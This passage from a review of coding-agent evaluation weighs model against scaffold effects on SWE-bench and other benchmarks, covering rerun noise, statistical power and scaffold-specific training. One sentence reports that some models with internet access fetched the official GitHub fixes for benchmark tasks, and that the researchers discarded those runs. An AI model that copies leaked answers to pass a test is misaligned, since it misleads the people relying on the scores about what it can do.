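Other papers compare the gap between the best and worst models with the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), twelve models in the OpenClaw scaffold passed between 4.3% and 21.1% of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% across five scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed between 13.2% and 20.4% across three. The paper concludes that the model's reasoning and knowledge are the dominant factor.

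Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, reach a different conclusion from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They found a 19.4-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds with one model, and a 22.8-point gap between Claude models in one scaffold. They take this to suggest that the scaffold can matter about as much as the model.

| Source | Gap between models | Gap between scaffolds |
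|---|---|---|
| *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 | 16.8 | 4.9 |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.8 | 7.2 |
| Dan and colleagues, average gaps | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, fitted | 47.9 | 37.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | 22.8 | 19.4 |

The gap between models is larger in every row, but the comparison is less fair to scaffolds in some rows than in others. *Agents' Last Exam* compares twelve models, but only five scaffolds with GPT-5.5 and three with Claude Opus 4.7. After the same bell-curve adjustment for group size as before, models vary about 2.4 times as much as scaffolds do with GPT-5.5, but only about 1.2 times as much as scaffolds do with Claude Opus 4.7. Three scaffolds are too few for a reliable estimate, but the paper's summary that models make roughly three times as much difference is too strong for Claude Opus 4.7, which passed over 50% more tasks in its best scaffold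 than in its worst.

The paper also supports its conclusion with an analysis of failures, most of which were errors of understanding or approach that it attributes to the model. But errors of understanding can also occur because the scaffold has hidden or discarded relevant information, so this attribution isn't safe.

The comparison by Hu and colleagues has the opposite bias. Its gap between models includes only Claude models, and adding other developers' models in the same scaffold could only widen that gap or leave it unchanged. Both of its gaps also come from a leaderboard where teams ran their own agents, so differences in settings and effort may have contributed. The experiment by Dan and colleagues is the most balanced, with three models and three scaffolds tested under the same conditions. Its gap between models is about 2.6 times its gap between scaffolds, but this result too depends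 on including Inkling.

### Results from other kinds of task

Models also seem to matter more than scaffolds in Exgentic, a broader experiment that Rodionov (2026) describes in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. Bandel and colleagues compared five general-purpose scaffolds and five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the scaffolds to each benchmark. Among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of scaffold, though the scaffold still made a noticeable difference for a given model.

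In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, however, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula much like Bulut's to 29,923 results from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover web browsing, scientific programming and customer service as well as bug fixing. The formula separates a model's overall effect from its advantage on a particular benchmark, and does the same for scaffolds. They found about a 50% probability that overall model effects vary more than overall scaffold effects, so the data favored neither.

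This result leaves the question open for those benchmarks and doesn't show that models and scaffolds matter equally. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate how much scaffolds vary. Most comparisons were also between a general scaffold and one designed for that benchmark. Those two kinds of scaffold probably differ more than two general coding products do, so the results may exaggerate how much scaffolds matter for someone choosing between general products.

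Hardy and colleagues found some evidence that scaffolds affect which tasks an agent solves. They estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they help with.

They also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 for the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. The leaderboard provides little information about agreement on bug fixing, because its 24 models on a small version of SWE-bench Verified appear in only 26 model-scaffold combinations.

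## Telling a scaffold's effect from chance

An agent rarely gets the same score twice, even with the same model, scaffold and tasks. Most published comparisons of scaffolds run each agent only once, so part of every reported gap is due to chance. To attribute a gap to the scaffold, a tester needs to know how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han measured this variation for three popular scaffolds and found that most of the differences in resolve rate were too small to distinguish from chance.

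### Why the same agent gets different scores

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. If testers set the temperature to zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes every run identical.

In practice, runs still differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers usually process several users' requests in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch's size can change how the server does the arithmetic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can switch which one is more probable. Changing the type or number of graphics processors can have the same effect, according to *Understanding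 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

One different word can change the rest of an agent's run, because everything the model writes becomes part of its later input. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to let programmers loop over a class called Paginator. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. The first run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, looked more carefully at the code and solved the task.

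Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each of the 12 setups ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and was never lower at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two runs of the same agent differ by about 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4 points about one time in 20.

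Other agents' scores can vary less between runs. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), five runs of one agent on the same 500 tasks all scored between 79.6% and 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the true standard deviation could be as high as 1 point. But because variation differs between agents, testers need to measure it in their own setup instead of using a figure from someone else's.

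Between identical runs, individual tasks change outcome much more often than the total score suggests. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, compared identical first attempts at temperature zero. With one model, 11.5% of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other, and with another model 12.7% of 820 tasks did. Most of these flips cancel out in the total because some go from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. If 13% of 500 tasks flip, that's 65 tasks, but the net change is typically about √65, or 8 tasks, which is 1.6 percentage points. On 45 tasks, the same rate gives about 6 flips and a typical net change of 2.4 tasks, or more than 5 percentage points.

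Rerunning a test on the same computers doesn't show how much the score depends on their memory and processing power, so comparing two scaffolds requires equal computing resources as well as reruns. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, one Claude model in one scaffold scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits on memory and processing power than with strict limits. Under strict limits, the system sometimes shut down a container for briefly using too much memory, and agents that began by installing large software packages could run out of memory before writing any code. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups match.

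### Seven models in three scaffolds, with reruns

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. They reran every model in at least one scaffold with nothing changed, and five of the seven in all three. The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, so the researchers discarded those results.

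They divided the tasks into two sets. The hard set has the 45 tasks that annotators thought would take a person more than an hour. The larger set has 447 others, of which the grader could score 445. All seven models ran on the hard set, and these are the numbers of tasks they passed in each run:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
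| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19, 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

(Technical faults removed two tasks from Qwen3.8-27B's first run in Claude Code and one from its second run in OpenCode.)

Each of the three scaffolds has the highest average with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie for highest with the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all the models, the scaffolds are within 1.5 points of each other, and none of the differences is significant.

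Several gaps that looked real in a first run shrank or disappeared in the next. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first run, but all three scaffolds passed 24 tasks in the second. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a significant difference even after correcting for comparing three pairs (p = 0.024). Someone who had made only the second run could have reported a scaffold effect, but over both runs together the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

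### Do different scaffolds solve different tasks?

If scaffolds are good at different tasks, swapping them should change more outcomes than rerunning the same scaffold. On the hard set, scaffold swaps and reruns both had a median flip rate of 13%, compared with 26% for model swaps. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, reruns flipped 6 to 8% of tasks and scaffold swaps flipped 7 to 8%.

This is good evidence that the three scaffolds don't solve very different sets of tasks, but flip rates are surprisingly insensitive to smaller effects. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p in scaffold X and q in scaffold Y. The chance that two runs disagree is:

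- 2p(1 − p) for two runs in X
- 2q(1 − q) for two runs in Y
- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for one run in each

The chance that a scaffold swap flips a task's result exceeds the average chance for reruns of the two scaffolds by exactly (p − q)². So if Y raised the chance of success on every task by 10 points, the resolve rate would rise by 10 points, but a swap would flip only 1 percentage point more of the tasks than a rerun (0.1² = 0.01), which is too small a difference to detect on 45 tasks. Model swaps flip about 13 percentage points more of the tasks than reruns do, which implies a typical difference of roughly 36 points in a task's chance of success. Scaffold swaps and reruns have the same median flip rate, 13%, so a difference that large between these scaffolds is unlikely, but the equal medians don't rule out a modest, consistent advantage.

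Liu and Han also checked which source files the agents edited on the hard set. For each pair of runs on a task, they divided the number of files edited in both by the number edited in either, so identical choices score 1. Reruns averaged 0.80, scaffold swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74. Only the model swaps differed detectably from reruns. The measure is coarse because most of these fixes touch one file, which agents find in most runs, and two agents can edit the same file but write quite different patches.

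Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably solves and another doesn't. Hao and colleagues had argued from single runs that different scaffolds lead the same model to different solutions. If that were true of these three, a scaffold such as OpenCode that alone solved a task in the first pair of runs should usually be the only one to solve it in the second. Using the two Qwen models on the hard set, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which exactly one of two scaffolds solved a task in each pair of runs. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, about what one would expect by chance.

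For comparison, they ran the same test on the two Qwen models in the same scaffold, and the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. This result is compatible with chance (p = 0.30), so the apparent contrast with the scaffolds may not be real. The test is probably too small to detect anything but a strong pattern, so scaffolds may still have weaker specialties.

### How large a difference can a benchmark detect?

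Liu and Han compare two single runs on the same tasks using McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks on which the runs disagree. If the scaffolds are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. With 45 tasks and a 13% flip rate, there are about six disagreements. The probability that all six favor the same scaffold is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, doubled because either scaffold could win. This is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A 5 to 1 split gives p = 0.22, and even a 5 to 0 split, with only five disagreements, gives p = 0.06. So one scaffold has to win all six disagreements, a lead of 13 points, for the result to be significant.

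Even if one scaffold solved every task on which two runs disagreed, the difference would often miss the threshold, because some pairs of runs disagree on fewer than six tasks. Liu and Han calculate that the test has at most a 62% chance of detecting any difference on 45 tasks, assuming that runs disagree on 14% of them. It detects a true difference of 12.9 points about half the time. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for (80% power), which requires at least 55 tasks at this rate of disagreement.

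The larger set can detect much smaller differences. If two runs again disagree on 14% of tasks, they disagree on about 62 of the 445, and a split of 40 to 22 is significant, which is a lead of 18 tasks, or 4 points. The true difference has to be about 5 points for the test to detect it four times in five, because chance will sometimes shrink the observed lead. Augment Code reported a two-point lead for its own product over Claude Code on 731 tasks, which is well below what one run of each could reliably detect.

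More runs also help. Bjarnason and colleagues give this formula for the number of runs each agent needs, at 80% power and the usual 0.05 threshold:

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The formula treats the 500 tasks as fixed. More runs can show that one agent is better on those tasks, but they can't make up for having too few tasks to represent a team's real work.

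Chance is an even bigger problem for a team that tests agents on a single task of its own, because the team can't average over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the accuracy of its predictions. They ran each combination of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) and two models 52 times. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than average scores did between the six combinations. When the researchers compared two scaffolds on the same model using three runs of each, the worse scaffold scored higher 28 to 44% of the time.

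They also switched from GLM-5.3-Flash to the larger GLM-5.3, which improved the results in all three scaffolds. They estimated that detecting an improvement of that size would take about 21 runs of each model, while detecting the largest gaps between scaffolds on one of these models would take 39 to 113 runs of each scaffold. So the model's effect was easier to detect than the scaffold's, but three runs would have been too few for either. These numbers come from one machine-learning task and may not apply to bug fixing.

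### Why failing to find a difference does not prove equality

A nonsignificant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. In the first runs with GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, Claude Code was 8.9 points ahead of OpenCode, with a 95% interval from 2.2 points behind to 19.5 points ahead. This doesn't show that the scaffolds perform equally well, since a lead of 15 points would also fit the data.

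An interval can support the claim that two scaffolds perform almost equally if it is narrow enough to exclude any difference a user would care about. Liu and Han call two scaffolds within 5 points of each other if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The differences on the larger set follow, in points, with their 90% intervals. A positive difference means the scaffold named first did better.

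| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

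Eight of the 12 intervals meet the standard. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. The researchers planned a margin of 10 points but tightened it to 5 after running the larger set. Choosing a margin at that stage is not ideal, but it doesn't affect the intervals, and readers can apply their own.

Although Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ greatly in complexity, the average difference between their scores over the four models is only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The average may be this small partly because differences on individual models cancel out. Claude Code is slightly ahead with the DeepSeek and Claude models and slightly behind with both Qwen models, but a test of whether the difference varies between models was inconclusive (p = 0.06). The evidence therefore supports a limit of 2 points on the average difference, but a looser limit of 5 points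 for each model separately.

Five points can also be a large difference for a strong agent, because it fails so few tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code failed 19 of the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds ran to completion, and mini-SWE-agent failed 27. The difference is only 2 points, but if it is real, Claude Code fails about 30% fewer tasks. It could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17 after correction), and the experiment is too small to tell.

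Results were similar on 400 spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the three scaffolds were all within 2 points of each other by the same standard. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Berkeley experiment in which swapping among Claude Code, Codex and Pi also moved pass rates by only a few points. That experiment used just 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, too few to rule out differences that would matter to most users.

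### Gaps that are too large for chance

These limits apply to three mature scaffolds, and other scaffolds can differ by much more. When Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs on 350 tasks, GLM 5.1 scored 10.2 points higher in Hermes Agent than in GenericAgent. If their flip rate was about 13%, rerun variation alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 or 3 points between such averages.

Bjarnason and colleagues found an even larger gap. At its recommended temperature, Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym, with 23.9% against 16.4% in nano-agent. Chance can't explain either difference. But nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per task and R2E-Gym only 100, so the lower limit may have caused some of Devstral-2's drop.

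With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 points below Claude Code and 9 below mini-SWE-agent on the larger set. This is the best-supported difference among the three scaffolds that Liu and Han tested. The likely cause is a limit of about 32,000 tokens on a single response. When the model reached the limit in the middle of its reasoning, OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, which ended 34 attempts. Of these, 33 failed and 32 left the code unchanged. Claude Code's responses also hit a limit in 52 attempts, but the scaffold prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended there. In mini-SWE-agent, the model never wrote a response that long.

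The cut-off responses probably explain about half of the deficit. Without the tasks on which either scaffold's run hit a limit, OpenCode trails by 3.4 and 4.6 points. The researchers also raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, with two runs under each limit. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with the explanation but not significant (p = 0.076). OpenCode's shorter time limit does not seem to be the cause, since no OpenCode run on the larger set reached it.

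Another attempted repair shows why such experiments need reruns of the unmodified scaffold. Liu and Han took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, either because a response was cut off or because it left the code unchanged, and gave OpenCode the continuation prompt that Claude Code uses. OpenCode then passed 63% of its attempts, but the unmodified version passed 59% when they reran it on the same tasks. Most of the apparent recovery was luck, because they had selected tasks on which the first run had gone badly.

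OpenCode's best result is with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, where it passed 27 tasks in each of two runs and mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. The average lead is 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. The evidence for this lead is weaker than for the deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. It is the largest of 21 differences on the hard set, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually exaggerated. With the same model on the larger set, OpenCode led by less than 2 points. Liu and Han don't identify a mechanism for the larger lead on the hard set. A team that uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for difficult bugs has good reason to try OpenCode, but it should run both scaffolds several times on its own tasks before counting on a 14-point gain.

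## Models and scaffolds built for each other

A model that learns to code inside one scaffold also learns to operate that scaffold. This complicates the comparisons so far, which treat models and scaffolds as parts that can be freely recombined. Small open models can lose much of what they gained from training when run in a different scaffold. The strongest commercial models usually perform well in their native scaffold, but often perform better in another.

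### How training ties a model to a scaffold

Many open coding models learn agent work by imitation. Researchers have a stronger "teacher" model attempt thousands of tasks in one scaffold, which records every prompt, action and tool output. They discard the runs whose patches fail the tests and train a smaller model on the rest. Training raises π(aₜ | cₜ), the probability that the smaller model takes the teacher's action aₜ in context cₜ. The scaffold assembled cₜ and accepts aₜ only in its own format, so the model learns to fix bugs and to operate this scaffold together, from the same examples.

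Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely, has the same problem. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three forms of overfitting to a scaffold. A model may write tool calls that a new scaffold can't read, do worse when the history is in a different order, or depend on the scaffold to tell it when to reflect and stop. Unreadable tool calls are probably the most damaging because, as *SERA* (2026) points out, a model that can't produce valid ones can't work as a coding agent at all.

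Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four fine-tuned models with the two base models they came from. They wrote a program that passes messages between a scaffold and any model, translating the format on the way, so the scaffolds themselves stayed unmodified. These are the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
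| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model, which was trained on OpenHands runs, scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego, also trained on OpenHands runs, drops by 44 points in OpenCode, mainly because OpenCode could not parse its tool calls. The two base models' scores vary by 21 and 14 points across scaffolds, less than those of any fine-tuned model. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the larger variation.

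That conclusion is too strong, because the base models had fewer points to lose. Moving from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent reduces the number of tasks solved by almost three-quarters for Qwen3-32B and by about half for SERA-32B, which was trained from it. In log-odds, the range is 1.5 for Qwen3-32B and 1.2 for SERA-32B. Five of the six OpenHands scores also come from earlier reports, so part of some drops may be due to different people running the tests. The Nebius model is better evidence for the conclusion, with a log-odds range of 1.3 against 0.9 for its base model.

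The table shows that the measured benefit of training depends on the scaffold used for testing. The Nebius fine-tuning added 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Testing only in OpenHands would therefore suggest almost four times the gain that mini-SWE-agent users get. However, SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6), so a model doesn't always gain most in the scaffold it was trained in.

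Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the models mainly pick up a scaffold's planning habits, such as how it breaks up the work and when it moves from exploring to editing. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs in which GLM-4.7 planned and solved tasks in Claude Code. Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The fine-tuned model did at least as well in a newer version of Claude Code, so it had not just memorized the details of one release.

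Thangarajah and colleagues describe the result as a skill that transfers between scaffolds, but most of the gain evidently did not transfer. A difference of 1.6 points between single runs could come from rerun variation alone, and 3.8 points is near the limit of what chance usually produces. They also report larger gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent, but in those comparisons only the trained model had a separate planning step. When both models plan first, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points.

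The gains from training on agent runs may also be limited to one kind of task. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested several public models trained on issue-fixing runs. The models had to write, complete or repair single methods in Django, the project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They generally did no better than the models they were trained from. The tests used no agent scaffold, so the result doesn't show whether the gains from training were tied to a scaffold or to fixing issues. Either way, a higher SWE-bench score after such training is weak evidence of better programming in general.

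### Can developers train a model for every scaffold?

Several developers now train models on runs from more than one scaffold. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on runs from six scaffolds, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code. When the team trained on runs from a single scaffold, the skills carried over poorly to others. Training in OpenHands helped little in SWE-agent, though the reverse worked moderately well. The team also found that training with more tool-call formats led to higher scores on SWE-bench Verified, even with the same amount of data.

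The finished Qwen3-Coder-Next model scored 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, 71.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 71.3% in OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores varied by 7.6 points in the same tests. Varied training would ideally produce such consistency, but the pattern did not hold on other tasks. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 56.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 64.3% in OpenHands.

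The KwaiKAT team randomizes the scaffold during training so that the model will learn what works in any scaffold. It trains the model in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and others, renames tools, rearranges their arguments, and adds realistic faults such as failed commands and truncated output. However, the team's main benchmark comparison uses only Claude Code, so it doesn't show how well this worked.

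Other developers train on several scaffolds and then specialize in one. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the two Laguna models first learned from a mixture of roughly 40 billion tokens, of which 1.3 billion came from runs of OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The developer then used its own production scaffold for reinforcement learning, with the same tools and message format that customers use. Any change to that scaffold therefore also changes what the next model learns.

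In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of training across scaffolds. They collected attempts by Qwen3-8B in four scaffolds and used them for reinforcement learning, comparing attempts at the same task either only within each scaffold or pooled across scaffolds. If every attempt at a task succeeds in scaffold A and fails in scaffold B, the model learns nothing from comparisons within each scaffold, because all the attempts in each group did equally well. Pooling encourages the actions from A and discourages those from B, which gives the model more to learn from but may teach it habits that suit only A.

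Neither method helped much. Averaged over the four training scaffolds, resolve rates rose by 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooling, and neither method produced a detectable gain in a fifth scaffold. The average score ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands, a 7.1-point difference between scaffolds, compared with 0.9 points between the six versions of the model. But all six were versions of the same weak model, and the training used only 183 tasks. The experiment suggests that training on a few scaffolds doesn't guarantee a portable model, but it is little evidence of what a large developer could achieve.

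A scaffold may also help a model more if the model is trained with it. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) compares scaffolds that give a model more or less information in ALFWorld, a simulated household. A more informative scaffold helped when it was in place during training, but adding it afterward recovered little of that benefit. If coding agents behave the same way, testing an already trained model in a new scaffold could underestimate how much that scaffold would help a model trained in it.

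### Do native scaffolds work best?

If developers train their models in the scaffolds they sell, those models will probably do worse in other scaffolds. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model ran in its developer's own scaffold and in deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with many developers' models. The tasks were private or newly published, so the models were unlikely to have memorized the answers.

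Arjmandi first ran both native agents once on 256 tasks. The main experiment used 80 of these, made up of all 24 that only one agent had solved, 28 that both had solved and 28 that neither had. Each model then attempted these 80 tasks twice in each scaffold.

| Model and tasks | Native scaffold | Neutral scaffold | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
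| Claude Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 19 contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Neither model had a detectable overall advantage in its native scaffold, although the intervals allow differences of several points either way. The near-zero average for Opus combines two large differences in opposite directions on different types of task. If the type of task made no difference, a contrast this large would appear by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. But Arjmandi chose this division of the tasks after seeing the results and no longer knows how many others were considered, and there are only 19 contest problems. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern. It would be premature for a team to avoid Claude's native scaffold for repository work because of this result.

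The result also depends on how slow runs are graded. Each run had 20 minutes, after which the grader tested whatever patch existed. Opus ran out of time in 32 of its 160 runs in the neutral scaffold but in only one in the native scaffold. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct patch. Counting such runs as failures, as originally planned, would have lowered Opus's score in the neutral scaffold to about 43% and put the native scaffold ahead by about 6 points for Opus and 3 for GPT-5.5. The advantage of native scaffolds may therefore come more from finishing on time than from finding correct fixes. This resembles the earlier finding that much of Codex's lead on Terminal-Bench disappears with longer time limits.

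In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared more scaffolds on a wider range of command-line and professional tasks. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The scores below range from 0 to 100. TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI give partial credit, while Terminal-Bench 4 does not.

| Benchmark and model | Native scaffold | Average of the four others | Best of the four others |
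|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench, Claude | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| TUA-Bench, GPT | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| ALE-CLI, Claude | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| ALE-CLI, GPT | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4, Claude | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4, GPT | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasize the last column, where another scaffold beats the native one in four of six cases. This comparison is slightly biased against native scaffolds, because luck probably raised the best of the four single-run scores. The native scaffold beats the average of the other four in five of six cases. It therefore seems a reasonable default, especially with Claude, for a team that can't run its own tests, but a team that can may find a better one.

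The results for DeepSeek are less favorable to native scaffolds. Li and colleagues group DeepSeek Harness with the general scaffolds, but DeepSeek makes it, so it is native to DeepSeek V4 Pro. On two of the three benchmarks, the model got its lowest score in DeepSeek Harness. On the third, it got its highest score there, but solved only 6 of 63 tasks, against 5 in the next-best scaffold. In the Qwen team's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, two models also scored lower in their native scaffolds than in the benchmark's own. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 53.9% in Claude Code and over 57% in the benchmark's scaffold, and Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 25.8% in Qwen Code and over 34% in the benchmark's.

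Some training results suggest that models are already better adapted to their native scaffolds. *Polar* (2026) runs reinforcement learning through existing scaffolds without modifying them. Li and colleagues report that the same model gained 0.6 points from this training in its native scaffold, Qwen Code, and 22.6 points in Codex. One explanation is that the model had already learned to use Qwen Code. A low starting score in Codex, perhaps caused by an unfamiliar tool format, would have left much more room for improvement.

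### How a pair can fit by accident

Some of the largest differences that Li and colleagues found involve models and scaffolds that nobody designed for each other. On the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, Claude solved 36 in OpenHands and 19 in Pi, while GPT solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, since Li and colleagues counted only one run per task. But Claude trailed GPT by 19 tasks in Pi, and rerun variation is very unlikely to explain a shift that large.

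Judging from the logs, it appears that how well a model suits a scaffold can depend on small habits, such as setting time limits on commands. Pi's command-line tool has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can use up all the remaining time. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on 56 to 67% of its commands in Pi, which offers some protection.

In the Pi scaffold, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, did not set a time limit on a command in a task that involved moving text in an image. The command started the image editor GIMP without an instruction to quit, so GIMP waited for more input until the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in another scaffold, openJiuwen, which stopped the command after five minutes and returned an error. Kimi then worked out what had gone wrong, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed the task. The Pi run therefore doesn't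 show that Kimi was unable to fix the problem, because Kimi never received an error message in that run.

Kimi also works poorly with OpenHands. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times, which happened in 55 of Kimi's runs. In 48 of them, Kimi kept calling the editing tool without the text to insert. It did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Li and colleagues assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves from a general framework, but they used the same version for every model and did not tune it for Kimi.

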